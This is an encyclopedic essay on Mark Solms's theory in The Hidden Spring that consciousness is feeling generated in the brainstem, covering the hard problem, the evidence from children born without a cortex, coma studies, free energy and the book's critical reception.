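# Mark Solms's The Hidden Spring: its theory of consciousness, its plan for a feeling machine, and its reception

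## The book, its argument from feeling and its reviewers

*The Hidden Spring: A Journey to the Source of Consciousness* is a book by the South African neuropsychologist and psychoanalyst Mark Solms, published in Britain in January 2021 and in the United States a month later. Solms tries to explain why some living things have experiences at all. He argues that consciousness is fundamentally feeling, such as hunger, fear, pain or relief. On this view, seeing, hearing and thinking become conscious only when a creature that already feels uses them.

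Solms places the source of feeling in the upper brainstem, the old core of the brain, whereas most neuroscientists think consciousness requires the cortex, the folded outer layer. He explains what feeling is for using the free-energy principle, a mathematical account of how organisms continue to exist. In the last chapter, he proposes to test the theory by building an artificial mind.

### Solms and his sources

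Solms was born in 1961 and studied neuropsychology, the science of how brain damage alters the mind, at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. He now holds the chair in that subject at the University of Cape Town. He made his name by showing that people can dream without REM sleep, the stage of rapid eye movements that his colleagues had more or less equated with dreaming. After moving to London in 1988, he trained as a psychoanalyst, which is unusual for a neuroscientist. In *Reply to Commentaries*, an answer to two critics in a psychoanalytic journal, Solms (2022) explains that neuroscience's neglect of subjectivity had frustrated him. He helped to found neuropsychoanalysis, which compares what patients report of their inner lives with what neurologists find in their brains.

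Solms regards his theory as a continuation of work that Sigmund Freud left unfinished. Freud learned physiology from Ernst Brücke, one of a circle of nineteenth-century scientists who held that only physical and chemical forces act in a living body. In 1895 Freud drafted a *Project for a Scientific Psychology*, which was to describe mental life as measurable states of material particles, but he abandoned it the next year. In *Précis of The Hidden Spring*, a fifteen-point summary of the book, Solms (2021) attributes the failure to a lack of methods. Solms also keeps Freud's definition of a drive as "a measure of the demand made upon the mind for work".

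The biology came from Jaak Panksepp, who studied emotion in animals by stimulating their brains electrically. He distinguished seven basic emotional systems in mammals and wrote their names in capitals: SEEKING, LUST, RAGE, FEAR, PANIC/GRIEF, CARE and PLAY. Solms had long been looking for something like this. *Corrective biology*, a study of neuropsychoanalysis, quotes him telling the field's first congress in 2000 that neuroscience and psychoanalysis would most likely meet in a theory of the basic mechanisms of emotion.

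The book's mathematics comes from Karl Friston, the British neuroscientist who developed the free-energy principle. Friston proposes that any system that continues to exist acts as if to minimise the mismatch between its model of the world and what it senses. He and Solms published "How and Why Consciousness Arises" in 2018, and Solms published his own paper on the hard problem and the free-energy principle in 2019. The book grew out of these papers and adds clinical cases and a good deal of Freud. Solms refers readers to the 2018 paper for the technical detail.

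### The hard problem

Solms adopts the American philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1974 definition of consciousness, by which a creature is conscious if there is "something it is like" to be that creature, from its own point of view. Presumably a bat is conscious in this sense and a brick is not.

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers turned this into a problem for neuroscience in 1995. If scientists worked out in full how the brain tells red from green, stores the result and acts on it, they would still not have explained why this processing comes with experience rather than going on "in the dark". Chalmers named this the hard problem, and he concluded that physics as it stands might have no room for consciousness. He suggested treating experience as a fundamental property of the universe, perhaps as the inner side of information.

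Before answering how the brain produces experience, Solms objects to the word "produces". He thinks the question is like asking how lightning produces thunder, when an electrical discharge causes both the flash and the bang, and the laws of electricity explain both. In the same way, he argues, brain activity and experience are two appearances of one underlying process, which a scientist observes from outside and the subject lives from inside. Philosophers call this position dual-aspect monism, and Solms does not claim to have invented it. He holds that neither appearance is more real than the other, so the task is to find the process behind both.

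In his Quillette review, *What Lies Beneath*, Sean Welsh draws the change as two diagrams. In Chalmers's version, an arrow runs from physiology to psychology. In Solms's version, one arrow runs from physics to physiology and another from physics to psychology. Welsh labels every arrow "? Causes", which is fair, because Solms has moved the unexplained step without explaining it. A physicist who knows what an electrical discharge does to the air can work out that there will be a flash and a bang, but no one has yet worked out from a description of a process that it must involve experience. The lightning analogy shows what form a solution would take if there were one, but Solms still has to argue that some natural process could not occur without experience.

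### The argument from feeling

Solms begins by conceding most of what Chalmers says. In 1996 the psychologist John Kihlstrom reviewed experiments in which people perceived and learned things without being aware of what they had perceived or learned. If seeing can happen without experience, an explanation of seeing cannot also explain experience. Solms therefore accepts that Chalmers was right about vision and almost everything else that cognitive scientists study. He concludes that the field picked the wrong example, and he blames Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, whose search for the physical basis of consciousness in the 1990s started from vision.

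Solms then turns to affect, meaning states that feel good or bad to whoever has them. "How can you have a feeling without feeling it?" he asks. A person may register a face without being aware of it, but an agony that hurts no one is hard to make sense of. Feeling, unlike vision, seems to be conscious by nature. So a scientist who worked out what feeling does, and by what mechanism, would have explained one kind of experience. If perception and thought get their consciousness from feeling, as Solms believes, an explanation of why they are conscious should follow.

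The argument bears directly on Chalmers's claim that there is no cognitive function for which we can say in advance that explaining it will automatically explain experience. In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) reply that perhaps he could say this only because he was talking about *cognitive* functions. They make their own claim only for feeling, and allow that some affective functions may well run unconsciously. They are also more modest about what explaining feeling would achieve than Solms was in 2021, when he wrote that the laws he invokes can explain why it feels like something to resist decay no less well than other laws explain other natural things. In 2026 he and his colleagues write that a mechanistic account of feeling "might therefore narrow the explanatory gap".

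Critics have challenged both premises. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, objects to the book's claim that we are unaware of most of what we perceive and learn. In *Mixed feelings about a hard problem*, the longer version of his review, on NeuroBanter, he writes that there is no good evidence for this. Solms could drop the word "most" and keep his argument, because some clear cases would be enough to show that perception can occur without experience. It would be a more serious problem for him if the laboratory cases all turned out to involve faint experiences that people fail to report, since vision would then seem much more like feeling.

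The other premise is that no affect is unconscious, and the dispute over it has mostly been about what Freud believed. Solms, who edited and translated the revised edition of Freud's psychological works, insists that Freud rejected unconscious affect "utterly, from first to last" and spoke of it only loosely. *Freud's 1926 conjecture is confirmed*, a paper that attacks Solms's theory on this point, cites passages against him from most of Freud's career, including one about affect that "had previously remained unconscious and suppressed".

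Freud's view cannot settle whether a feeling can be unconscious, though. A man may slam doors all evening, deny that he is angry, and admit the next day that he was. He may have felt an anger he did not recognise, or he may have been in an angry state that he did not feel until later. Solms distinguishes *needs*, which the body registers and often deals with unconsciously, from *feelings*, which are needs that have become conscious. For example, a person's body can be short of water for some time before they feel thirsty. By this definition no feeling can be unconscious, so the argument may be partly about the word "feeling" rather than about brains.

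### Does it win by definition?

Everyone agrees that an unfelt feeling is impossible by definition, but Chalmers's question was about processes. The brain process that Solms identifies with feeling, whichever it is, tracks how well a bodily need is being met, ranks that need against others and steers behaviour accordingly. One can describe all of this without using the word "feeling" and still ask why the process is felt at all, when it might have happened without feeling, as other brain processes do.

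Christopher Mole (2021), reviewing *The Hidden Spring* in the *Times Literary Supplement*, notes that Solms first claims that certain adjustments of our basic appetites constitute "feelings", which Mole calls a somewhat technical use of the term, and then asserts that these feelings are necessarily conscious. If "feelings" has its technical sense in the first claim and its everyday sense in the second, the gap that Chalmers pointed to is still there.

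Solms anticipated this objection. "This is not a semantic point," he writes in the précis, because very small injuries to the upper brainstem abolish consciousness and the same region, he argues, generates affect. If he is right about the anatomy, every other kind of consciousness depends on feeling, and that would be a major discovery. It would still be a discovery about where consciousness arises and in what order, whereas Chalmers, who never denied that experience goes with particular brain events, asked why it does.

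Paul Schwartz made the same complaint from a psychoanalyst's side, accusing Solms of defining drives as conscious and then concluding that drives must be conscious. Solms denied this. He pointed out that Freud's definition ties a drive to a demand on the *mind*. The body's control of blood pressure makes no such demand, so Solms calls that a "need" and keeps "drive" for needs that we feel. This distinction is reasonable and clears him of arguing in a circle, but he still has to explain why the change from a need to a drive should involve feeling and not just a change of priority.

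In the précis Solms makes a different argument. He grants that some mechanism without consciousness could perhaps have done the job for which consciousness evolved, but says the same is true of legs. Plenty of animals get about without them, and we have legs because they worked well for us. Biologists do not demand proof that nothing else could have done the work of legs, and he argues that we should not set the bar higher for consciousness than for other biological problems.

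This seems right as an answer to a question about evolution. Evolution uses what it has, and the fact that snakes move without feet is no argument against feet. But the comparison with legs fits the hard problem poorly. Once we know how an animal's bones, muscles and nerve signals work, we can see that it will walk, and it makes no sense to imagine them all working as usual without the walking. People can imagine the mechanism Solms describes working as usual without any feeling, or think they can. Solms may reply that they are mistaken, but he would then need to show it from the mechanism, as one can with legs.

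The swap argument, which Solms and colleagues make in the 2026 paper, comes closer to doing so. It starts from a puzzle of John Locke's. If grass looked to you the way blood looks to me, and the other way round, we would both still call grass green and stop at the same traffic lights, and neither of us would ever find out. But if pleasure and pain were swapped, someone who enjoyed burns and suffered from eating would surely make choices that ruled out a long life. It seems, then, that the feel of pain affects what we do, even if the feel of a colour could make no difference.

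In a footnote, the team concedes that the swap shows only that *if* an affect is conscious, its character is under constraints that would not apply to a purely perceptual state. That condition is a large assumption. The argument gives people who already accept that animals feel a good reason to think that pain could not have felt like pleasure, and so that feelings matter to survival, but it does not explain why a damage signal should feel like anything. It is also unclear what exactly gets swapped. If the wiring that makes us pull away from fire changes along with the feeling, the change in behaviour is no surprise. If only the feeling changes and every nerve cell fires as before, we can say that behaviour would differ only by assuming either that the feeling does something beyond the firing or that the two could never be separated. Solms believes they could not, but he started from this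 dual-aspect view, and the swap does not prove it.

Solms and colleagues also directly answer why anyone should experience affect, by listing three of its properties. Affect is subjective because it is good or bad *for* somebody. A lack of oxygen, for example, is bad for the animal that needs it but makes no difference to the universe. Affect is qualitative because needs differ in kind, so no amount of water makes up for a lack of sleep. It is salient because only the needs that are pressing at the moment stand out. Solms and colleagues write that a state with these three properties just *is* a feeling.

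They use the example of Mary, the philosopher Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist, who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen a colour. Most readers agree that she learns something when she first sees red. They say that if she had studied affect, she would have known from the facts alone that there must be something it is like to be such a system.

Whether the three features amount to feeling depends on how much the words for them are taken to mean, and the authors say openly that they use those words in their "most deflationary sense". In that sense, a hospital's shortage of blood has all three features. It is bad for the hospital but neither good nor bad for the universe, spare beds do not make up for it, and it goes to the top of the agenda only when it is urgent. Yet hardly anyone thinks that the hospital feels it. Solms would not grant a system feelings on the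 basis of these features alone. He would also require, above all, a boundary and an uncertain model of its own needs, which belong to his free-energy account.

Nagel, who did much to frame the problem, has responded more favourably to the argument than one might expect. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for a creature that is physically identical to a human being but has no experience. An "affective zombie" would have affect that it does not experience. According to Solms and colleagues, Nagel accepted in his 2021 comment on the book that such a creature is logically impossible. They also quote a 2023 lecture in which he called Solms's case for affect as the core of conscious experience "persuasive". Nagel added that if there is evidence for the kind of monism he favours, it should appear in its purest form in such things as bodily pleasure and pain, hunger and thirst.

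This does support Solms, but it doesn't show that he has solved the hard problem. If affect means something felt, then affect without experience is impossible. But that doesn't rule out a creature with all of our regulating machinery and no affect, which is the case that troubles people who take the hard problem seriously. Nagel's remark about evidence is also conditional, and concerns only where to look for an explanation. Solms seems to be in a strong position on where to look. If some mechanism does explain experience, hunger is a better place to search for it than the colour red, because hunger plainly does something and much of the rest of the mind may depend on states like it.

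### The reviews

The publishers advertised *The Hidden Spring* (2021) as a solution. On their pages for the book, Profile Books says that Solms "appears to have made a breakthrough", and W. W. Norton promises "a revelatory new theory of consciousness". The reviewers mostly admired the book's ambition but doubted the result.

Seth (2021), reviewing *The Hidden Spring* for *Times Higher Education*, was not convinced by Solms's treatment of the hard problem, his brainstem claim or his blueprint for a conscious machine. He still called the book a welcome contribution, because Solms ties consciousness to our nature as living creatures, as Seth does in his own work. Mole thought the book would be the greatest on psychology in a century if it did all it claims. He found the theory plausible where clinical observation supports it, but found Solms "less sure-footed" where the case needs philosophy.

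In *Stem Subjects*, a review for the *Literary Review*, the psychologist and novelist Charles Fernyhough praised the book's explanation of how brains predict. But he complained that much of the argument consists of evolutionary stories no one can test, and that Solms dismisses the main rival theories in a single paragraph. He called the book "bold, thorough, occasionally infuriating and always wildly ambitious". In Publishers Weekly's notice, *The Hidden Spring* (2021), the reviewer found the prose hard going and the discussion of conscious machines "somewhat manically written", but found much to consider for readers who persist. Welsh, the most favourable of these reviewers, judged Solms's views well grounded in evidence and recommended the book without reservation.

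Specialist journals also discussed the book. Joseph LeDoux, whose cortical theory of emotion Solms rejects, reviewed it for *Psychoanalytic Psychology* (LeDoux, 2022). *Consciousness, Cortex, and Neuropsychoanalysis*, by Ing, Uttarwar and colleagues, discusses it together with *Feeling & Knowing* by the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who also treats feeling as fundamental to consciousness.

The fullest exchange took place in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which published a symposium on the book at the end of 2021, opening with a précis by Solms. The commentators included the philosophers Nagel and Daniel Dennett, who had disagreed about consciousness for decades. Nagel held that science had no idea how to account for experience, while Dennett held that the hard problem rests on an illusion. Dennett called his piece "The User-Illusion of Consciousness". Another commentary, *Consciousness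 and Felt Uncertainty* (2021), took its title from Solms's formula for what consciousness is.

The French neurologist Lionel Naccache wrote as a defender of the global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to its own subsystems. According to his abstract, in ScienceGate's listing for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, he discusses points of agreement and disagreement, then makes two proposals for fitting some of Solms's key concepts into the workspace theory. Solms answered his commentators in a 27-page response, nearly twice the length of his précis.

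## Children born without a cortex: the evidence for the brainstem

If feeling comes from the upper brainstem, someone born without a cortex should still be able to feel. Solms's main evidence for this comes from children with hydranencephaly, a rare condition in which a fetus loses most of its cerebral hemispheres, usually because their blood supply fails. The body reabsorbs the dead tissue, and fluid fills the space inside a normally shaped skull. According to *Hydranencephaly*, a clinical paper, most affected children die before birth. The survivors suck, swallow and move their limbs much as other newborns do, and doctors sometimes notice nothing until a baby misses the usual milestones months later.

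### What the children do

Doctors have routinely classed these children as vegetative, meaning awake but unaware. In 1999 the neurologist Alan Shewmon and two colleagues disputed this. They had examined four of the children at home and judged them all conscious by the ordinary standards of a neurological examination.

The Swedish neuroscientist Bjorn Merker then observed such children himself. He joined an internet group for their parents, read more than 26,000 of their messages, and in October 2004 spent a week with five of the families, mostly around Disney World (Merker, 2007). The children were between ten months and five years old. Bower (2007) writes in *Consciousness in the Raw*, a report for *Science News*, that each had been born missing roughly 80 percent of the brain.

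Merker found the children responsive and often alert. They smiled and laughed when pleased, and fussed, arched their backs or cried when displeased. A familiar adult could lead them from smiling through giggling to great excitement. Some kicked at trinkets hanging within reach and seemed to enjoy the noise. They also had absence seizures, which are brief lapses of awareness, and their parents could easily tell when a child was "off talking with the angels" and when she was back. Merker gives these seizures a lot of weight, since a child would have to be aware beforehand to lose awareness. The argument is good if the seizures interrupt awareness and not just responding.

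Because nine children is a small sample, Barb Aleman, who founded the parents' group, surveyed 108 caregivers. Aleman and Merker (2014) report in *Consciousness without cortex* that 96 percent of respondents said their child felt pain, 91 percent that the child cried and 89 percent that the child smiled. Two thirds reported signs of fear or dislike, and 88 percent said the child recognised certain voices.

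Other answers were less encouraging. Only 31 percent of caregivers could build up play in which the child got increasingly excited, so the lively games Merker saw may be beyond most of these children. Only 9 percent had ever seen the child touch or rub a sore part of the body, though severe motor disability may explain that. The caregivers were also volunteers from a support group, and a loving parent may read too much into a smile. But they had watched the children for years, whereas doctors mostly see them in their first year, when they are often ill.

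### Rats without a cortex

Removing a rat's cortex causes roughly the same damage that a stroke does in these children. In the studies Merker reviews, rats without a cortex stood, climbed, groomed, swam, played and defended themselves, and did as well as intact rats on a number of learning tests. Females that lost the cortex soon after birth grew up to raise pups, although they were worse mothers in some respects.

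Panksepp once tested whether people could tell a rat without a cortex from a normal one. *Affect before diagnosis* (2026), a paper that presents the case for subcortical feeling to psychiatrists, describes how sixteen graduate students each watched a pair of rats for thirty minutes. One rat had lost its cortex at three days old and the other had undergone a sham operation. Twelve students picked the wrong rat as the one without a cortex, mostly because the damaged rat seemed more engaged and exploratory. Sixteen people guessing at random would do at least that badly about one time in 26. The result is good evidence that the students couldn't recognise the damaged rats, but weaker evidence that those rats were livelier.

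It is harder to show that such an animal feels anything. Cats without a cortex fly into extreme rages at mild provocation, but physiologists called this "sham rage" because they doubted that the cats were really angry. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* reports a more telling finding. Electrical stimulation below the level of the cortex still works as a reward for rats without a cortex, which keep doing whatever brings on the current, as though they like it.

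### Source or power supply

Solms argues first that the brainstem is necessary for consciousness, which almost everyone accepts. He then argues that it also generates a consciousness of its own, with affect as its content, which most neuroscientists reject. They hold that the reticular activating system, the brainstem cell groups that arouse the rest of the brain, sets only the level of consciousness, while the cortex supplies the contents. Christof Koch, Crick's closest collaborator, called the deep brainstem nuclei "enablers" but not "content-providers".

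Solms (2019) argues in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* that scientists introduced this distinction to rescue a theory. Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun had found that damage to the core of the brainstem abolishes consciousness in cats. On the classical theory, cutting off the cortex's sensory input should also have abolished it, but did not. By Solms's account, they still placed consciousness in the cortex and gave the brainstem the job of adjusting its amount. He may be right about the history, but a distinction introduced to rescue a theory can still be correct.

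The best-known modern evidence for the first step comes from research on coma. In *A human brain network derived from coma-causing brainstem lesions*, Fischer and colleagues (2016) made a point-by-point comparison of 12 brainstem injuries that had caused coma and 24 that had not. Coma was associated with damage to a small region in the upper pons, the part of the brainstem just below the midbrain. According to Harvard Medical School's *How Do You Know You Know?*, ten of the 12 coma injuries involved that region, compared with one of the other 24.

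Citing this study, Solms writes in the précis that damage to just two cubic millimetres of this tissue "reliably obliterates consciousness as a whole". This claim is too strong, because two patients were in a coma without damage to the region and one had damage there without coma. The study also identified the region by finding where larger injuries overlapped, so it does not show what an injury of only two cubic millimetres would do. *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury* (2025) attributes coma to combined damage across the arousal network rather than the loss of a single nucleus.

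The coma evidence also has little bearing on the periaqueductal grey (PAG), the midbrain region where Solms thinks all needs converge. In *Neuroanatomical correlates of brainstem coma*, Parvizi and Damasio (2003) studied nine coma patients, four of whom had damage only in the pons, which left the midbrain intact.

Even if the figure of two cubic millimetres were exact, it would support only the first step. Unplugging a radio stops the music, but the plug doesn't make the music. Similarly, if brainstem damage abolishes consciousness, the brainstem might produce consciousness or only power the part that does, since consciousness would be lost in either case. To find out which, one would have to remove the rest of the brain and see whether consciousness remained.

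Solms thinks that nature has done this. He writes that there is no cortical consciousness without brainstem arousal, "but the converse does not apply", and concludes that the brainstem generates consciousness. Everyone agrees that cortical consciousness depends on the brainstem. The evidence that brainstem consciousness can exist without the cortex comes from the children and the rats. For the argument to work, they must both be conscious and lack a working cortex.

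Several findings fit the power-supply reading at least as well. Fischer and colleagues found that in healthy people, activity at the coma site correlates with activity in two parts of the cortex, one in the insula and one in the anterior cingulate. In patients with disorders of consciousness, the connection between those two areas was more disrupted than other brain networks were. Massachusetts General Hospital (2024) describes research that identified another brainstem region, the ventral tegmental area, as a hub linking the arousal network to a large network in the cortex. One of the researchers, Brian Edlow, hopes that stimulating this region will help people recover from coma, because it connects to so many regions "critical to consciousness".

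Snider, Hsu and colleagues (2020) report in *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem* that cortical damage can abolish consciousness too. Their title also links those lesions to the brainstem, so both sides could cite the result as support.

### Evidence from people who can speak

Solms also offers evidence for the second step from adults who can describe what they feel. When surgeons stimulate the PAG or parts of the reticular activating system in psychiatrically healthy patients, he writes, the patients report intense emotion for as long as the current lasts. His example is a 2008 case report by Patric Blomstedt and colleagues on a patient who became severely depressed during an operation when surgeons stimulated the substantia nigra, a midbrain nucleus rich in dopamine cells.

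Solms says there can be "no higher standard of proof" that these regions generate affect, since nobody can observe another person's experience directly. The patient's words are excellent evidence of despair but weaker evidence of where it arose, because this patient had a cortex, and the current may have worked by changing the signals that reached it. Solms's argument from drugs has the same weakness. Antidepressants and antipsychotics act on chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine, whose source cells lie in the upper brainstem, but those cells also supply the cortex.

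In 2000 Antonio Damasio and colleagues used PET, which maps brain activity, to scan people who had made themselves feel fear, sadness, anger or joy. According to Solms, activity peaked in the upper brainstem while the cortex became less active. This is some evidence against the view that the cortex creates emotion. But a cortex that is less active overall may still contain a few very active areas, and a scan shows which regions are active during a feeling without showing which of them produces it.

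Solms's evidence against particular cortical theories is better. The neuroscientist A. D. Craig placed feeling in the insula, but Damasio, Hanna Damasio and Daniel Tranel reported in 2013 that feelings persist after damage to the insula on both sides. *The "Id" Knows More than the "Ego" Admits* (Solms and Panksepp, 2012) reproduces an interview with a man who had lost both insulas completely to a viral infection. Asked what he would say if told that he wasn't there, he replied, "I'd say you've gone blind and deaf." When the interviewer suggested that his mind might be somebody else's, he asked when he had had the brain transplant.

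He evidently still had a self, and a sense of humour. The case is also a reason not to read too much into the insula's link with the coma site. But as Solms and Panksepp acknowledge, it refutes only Craig's version of the cortical theory, because the man still had most of his cortex. Solms adds that people who lose the prefrontal lobes, where other theorists place emotion, tend to become more emotional. Each of these patients is missing a different part of the cortex, though, and the cortex might generate feeling in more than one place.

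### How much cortex is left

The children are missing far more cortex, but seldom all of it. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* points out that a scan from Shewmon's study shows a remnant of the frontal lobe. Cortex at the back of the brain often survives, and Ing and colleagues attribute this to timing. The condition probably begins when both carotid arteries close, after other arteries have started to supply the occipital lobes, where visual cortex lies.

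Ing and colleagues see no good reason why this tissue should not work. They cite the one published PET scan of a patient with hydranencephaly, a 16-year-old whose occipital and frontal remnants were taking up glucose, as working tissue does. Tests usually find no electrical response to visual stimuli in these children, but Ing and colleagues suggest that the damage may lie in the pathways to the visual cortex and not in the cortex itself. They add that a brain injured before birth can reorganise far more than an adult's. They argue that the remnants and the reorganisation together "may well be sufficient to support consciousness".

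Merker had answered some of this in advance. The remnants of cortex can be scarred, and they may have lost their connections to the thalamus, the relay station beneath the cortex. His best argument is that visual cortex often survives and auditory cortex rarely does, so if the children relied on the remnants to see and hear, they should see better than they hear. But in the caregivers' survey, 93 percent said their child could hear, and only 31 percent gave an unqualified yes about sight. The brainstem has its own hearing pathways, which are intact in these children, while the condition often damages the optic nerve.

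Merker's comparison is strong evidence that the remnants of cortex are not simply performing their usual functions. It is weaker evidence against reorganisation, and Solms's own evidence for the cortex's adaptability counts against him here. He cites experiments in which auditory cortex came to process visual input after researchers rerouted the optic nerve to it. Perhaps a remaining patch of visual cortex could come to process sound. Nobody seems to have shown this in a child with hydranencephaly, but the comparison does not exclude it.

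What the typical child with hydranencephaly can do is not evidence about the brainstem alone. *A rare variation of hydranencephaly*, a case report, lists the thalamus and the basal ganglia, which both lie above the brainstem, among the parts that usually survive. The cleanest case dates from 1926, when a neurologist named Gamper described and filmed a girl in his care who had been born without hemispheres and who smiled as other children do. After her death he found no nervous tissue above the thalamus, and even the thalamus had not been working. Leftover cortex cannot explain her smile, so the human brainstem can evidently produce one by itself, but this does not show whether she felt anything when she smiled.

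### Does a child who smiles feel anything?

In his NeuroBanter review, Seth agrees that doctors should not assume children born without a cortex are unconscious, but thinks "it remains a leap to assume the opposite".

A condition called pathological laughing and crying shows why one might hesitate to infer emotion from behavior. *Differential Hemispheric Lateralization of Emotions and Related Display Behaviors* describes patients who burst into realistic laughter or tears over trivial things, usually without feeling the matching emotion. The most common cause is damage on both sides to the motor areas of the cortex or to their pathways down to the brainstem. A convincing display of emotion can therefore occur without the emotion, or at least without one the patient can report.

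But the patients' outbursts are all-or-nothing and don't suit the occasion, whereas the children cry with varying intensity and smile at familiar voices. In the survey, 89 percent of caregivers said that one person could comfort their child better than another. This behaviour makes it more likely that the children feel something, although a determined sceptic could say that a brain might learn to recognise voices and vary its responses without experiencing anything.

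Solms replies that the burden of proof lies with whoever denies consciousness to someone who seems conscious. We never observe anyone else's experience, and we accept it in other people because of how they behave. He writes that these children show basic emotions by "any reasonable standard".

This is surely the right rule for treating the children. Merker reports that some medical staff are surprised when parents ask for pain relief for a crying child during an invasive procedure, and wrongly refusing it would be far worse than giving it needlessly. The rule is less convincing as a way to choose between theories. We credit other people with feelings partly because their brains are like ours, but these children lack the cortex, the part whose importance is in dispute.

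Seth's other objection is that cortical networks are the best guide to recovery from coma and the vegetative state. This supports the mainstream view, but the evidence comes from people whose brains developed with a cortex. Doctors also judge recovery largely by whether a patient can follow instructions or communicate, which takes a good deal of cortex, so they might not count a patient who felt only discomfort as recovered. Solms accepts that conscious perception and thought need the cortex, so he too would expect cortical activity to track their return.

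Solms calls the brainstem "primitive tissue", but *Mark Solms' theory of consciousness*, a review on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, objects that the forebrain is also ancient. Even fish have one, including a pallium, the precursor of the mammalian cortex. Merker is more careful, saying only that the brainstem system evolved long before the hemispheres *expanded* in mammals. The objection removes one reason for favouring the brainstem, that it came first, but does not affect the evidence from the children.

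### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not settled the matter. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, sense that the field has reached "an uneasy stasis", and cite a review that counted more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness. They also cite an analysis of experiments on these theories, in which only 15 percent of the experiments ended up challenging a theory and only 7 percent set out to test more than one. They want a test that could show whether an infant, a patient or an animal is conscious. Without one, both sides can keep interpreting the children's smiles differently. *Affect before diagnosis* calls the case for subcortical feeling "multiple, diverse, and converging", but relies heavily on the older experiments with cats and rats.

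Sladky (2026), in *From hidden springs to endless oceans*, accepts much of what Solms says about the brainstem but disagrees about what consciousness is like at its simplest. Solms thinks it is always a feeling that matters to some self. Sladky points to reports of pure awareness with no sense of self, and suggests that such states depend on the hippocampus, best known for its role in memory, and the areas connected to it. He proposes to test this by training people in a brain scanner to increase activity in these regions. If he is right, feeling may well arise below the cortex, as Solms believes, without being the basis of every conscious state.

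## Escaping a smoke-filled room: free energy and felt uncertainty

If feeling arises in the brainstem, Solms still has to explain what it does there. He starts with breathing. A healthy body keeps its blood oxygen and carbon dioxide within narrow limits, and most of the time the brainstem manages this without our noticing. This is an example of homeostasis, in which a mechanism measures a vital quantity, compares it with the range that permits survival and corrects any deviation. A thermostat does the same for the temperature of a house. Solms does not think thermostats are conscious, nor does he claim that homeostasis alone produces feeling.

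### What air hunger is for

Suppose the room fills with smoke. Breathing faster no longer helps, because the air is bad. In the précis, Solms asks how someone who has never been in a burning building would know which way to turn. They have no reflex or past experience to rely on. But they now feel short of air, and the feeling gets worse in one direction and eases in another. If breathing gets harder as they try a corridor, they can turn back. Solms concludes that feeling exists to guide choice where neither evolution nor learning has supplied a response.

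Solms and colleagues compare this with what would happen to animals that could not feel. Trapped in the same fire, they would move more or less at random. The few that happened to go the right way would survive and pass on any genes that had inclined them to do so, and their descendants might eventually have an instinct for escaping fires. An animal that feels how it is doing can change course in time to escape, whereas evolution solves the problem only after most of the animals have died.

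The advantage is real, but it comes from having a running measure of success, which an animal might have without feeling it. Some bacteria find food, even in a dish they have never been in, by comparing the concentration of nutrients now with the concentration a moment ago. If it is rising they swim on, and if it is falling they tumble and set off in a new direction.

In *How and Why Consciousness Arises*, Solms and Friston (2018) hold that even single-celled protozoa must have affect in the paper's technical sense, but they do not claim that protozoa feel as we do. So an escape that involves only one need and one gradient cannot show why escaping should involve experience. Solms's case depends more on what happens when an animal has several needs at once.

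### Which need a person feels

Someone in a fire may be frightened, hot, short of air and in need of a toilet, but they cannot act on all these needs at once. Solms thinks the brain chooses among them mainly in the PAG, where he says the error signals from every need converge. Following Merker, he argues that the brain ranks the needs there against one another and against current opportunities, which the neighbouring superior colliculi represent in a rough two-dimensional map. The person feels the highest-ranked need and acts on it voluntarily, while reflexes and habits deal with the others. That is why people fleeing danger may wet themselves without thinking about it. When life is calmer, opportunities count for more, and a lecturer may not notice a full bladder until the talk is over.

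Solms argues that the brain has to treat each need as a category of its own, because needs cannot simply be added up. Take someone whose fear stands at 5 out of 10 and whose sleepiness stands at 9 out of 10. If these made a total need of 14 out of 20, the person could reduce it most by going to sleep, even with whatever frightened them still in the room. Someone at 8 out of 10 for both overheating and suffocation could halve the total by keeping away from the flames, but would then suffocate. Fixed weights would not solve the problem, because the relative importance of needs changes. For example, hunger may outrank fatigue up to a certain level, after which fatigue outranks hunger.

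This is a good argument against a simple sum. *Of Hidden Springs and Endless Oceans*, a preprint on the theories of Solms and Seth, calls their appeal to goals that are hard to reconcile a "compelling" ecological argument for integrated experience. But a computer program could combine needs in other ways, for instance by treating any need above a threshold as an emergency. In a footnote, Solms and colleagues also allow that an organism must finally choose between plans by a single number, which it calculates from a model that keeps the needs apart. So Solms's claim is only that the brain has to keep the needs separate until it calculates that number.

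### Markov blankets and free energy

Solms borrows Friston's explanation of why homeostasis exists. Anything that lasts must keep itself distinct from its surroundings. The free-energy principle describes the boundary between the two as a Markov blanket, made up of sensory and active states. The outside affects the inside only through the sensory states, and the inside affects the outside only through the active ones. In statistical terms, anyone who knew the exact state of the blanket would learn nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside.

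For the person in the fire, the sensory states include the activity of receptors that respond to carbon dioxide, and the active states include the muscles of the chest and legs. The air, the lungs and the blood are all outside the blanket, because Solms draws it around the nervous system, which has to infer the condition of the body much as it infers the layout of the building. The inference can go wrong because air hunger depends mostly on carbon dioxide. Carbon monoxide, which kills many people in fires, causes little air hunger, so its victims may be dying from lack of oxygen while their breathing feels normal.

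Variational free energy measures how badly a system's beliefs fit what it observes:

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)]

Here s is the hidden state of the world, such as which of two corridors leads out, and o is an observation, such as easier breathing. The term q(s) is the probability the person currently gives each possible state. The term p(o,s) is the probability, under the person's model, of that state and observation occurring together. It equals the probability of the state before the observation times the probability of the observation if that state is real. E_q is the average over the possible states, weighted by q(s). The result is in nats, a unit of information like the bit, because ln is the natural logarithm.

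An observation's surprisal, −ln p(o), is large when the model gives the observation a low probability. F is never smaller than the surprisal, and equals it only when q(s) is the best belief the evidence allows. In *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, a review of theories built on these ideas, Rorot (2021) explains that a system generally cannot compute surprisal, so it has to use the upper bound F instead. The system can lower F by changing its beliefs to fit the evidence, or by acting so that the evidence comes to fit its beliefs.

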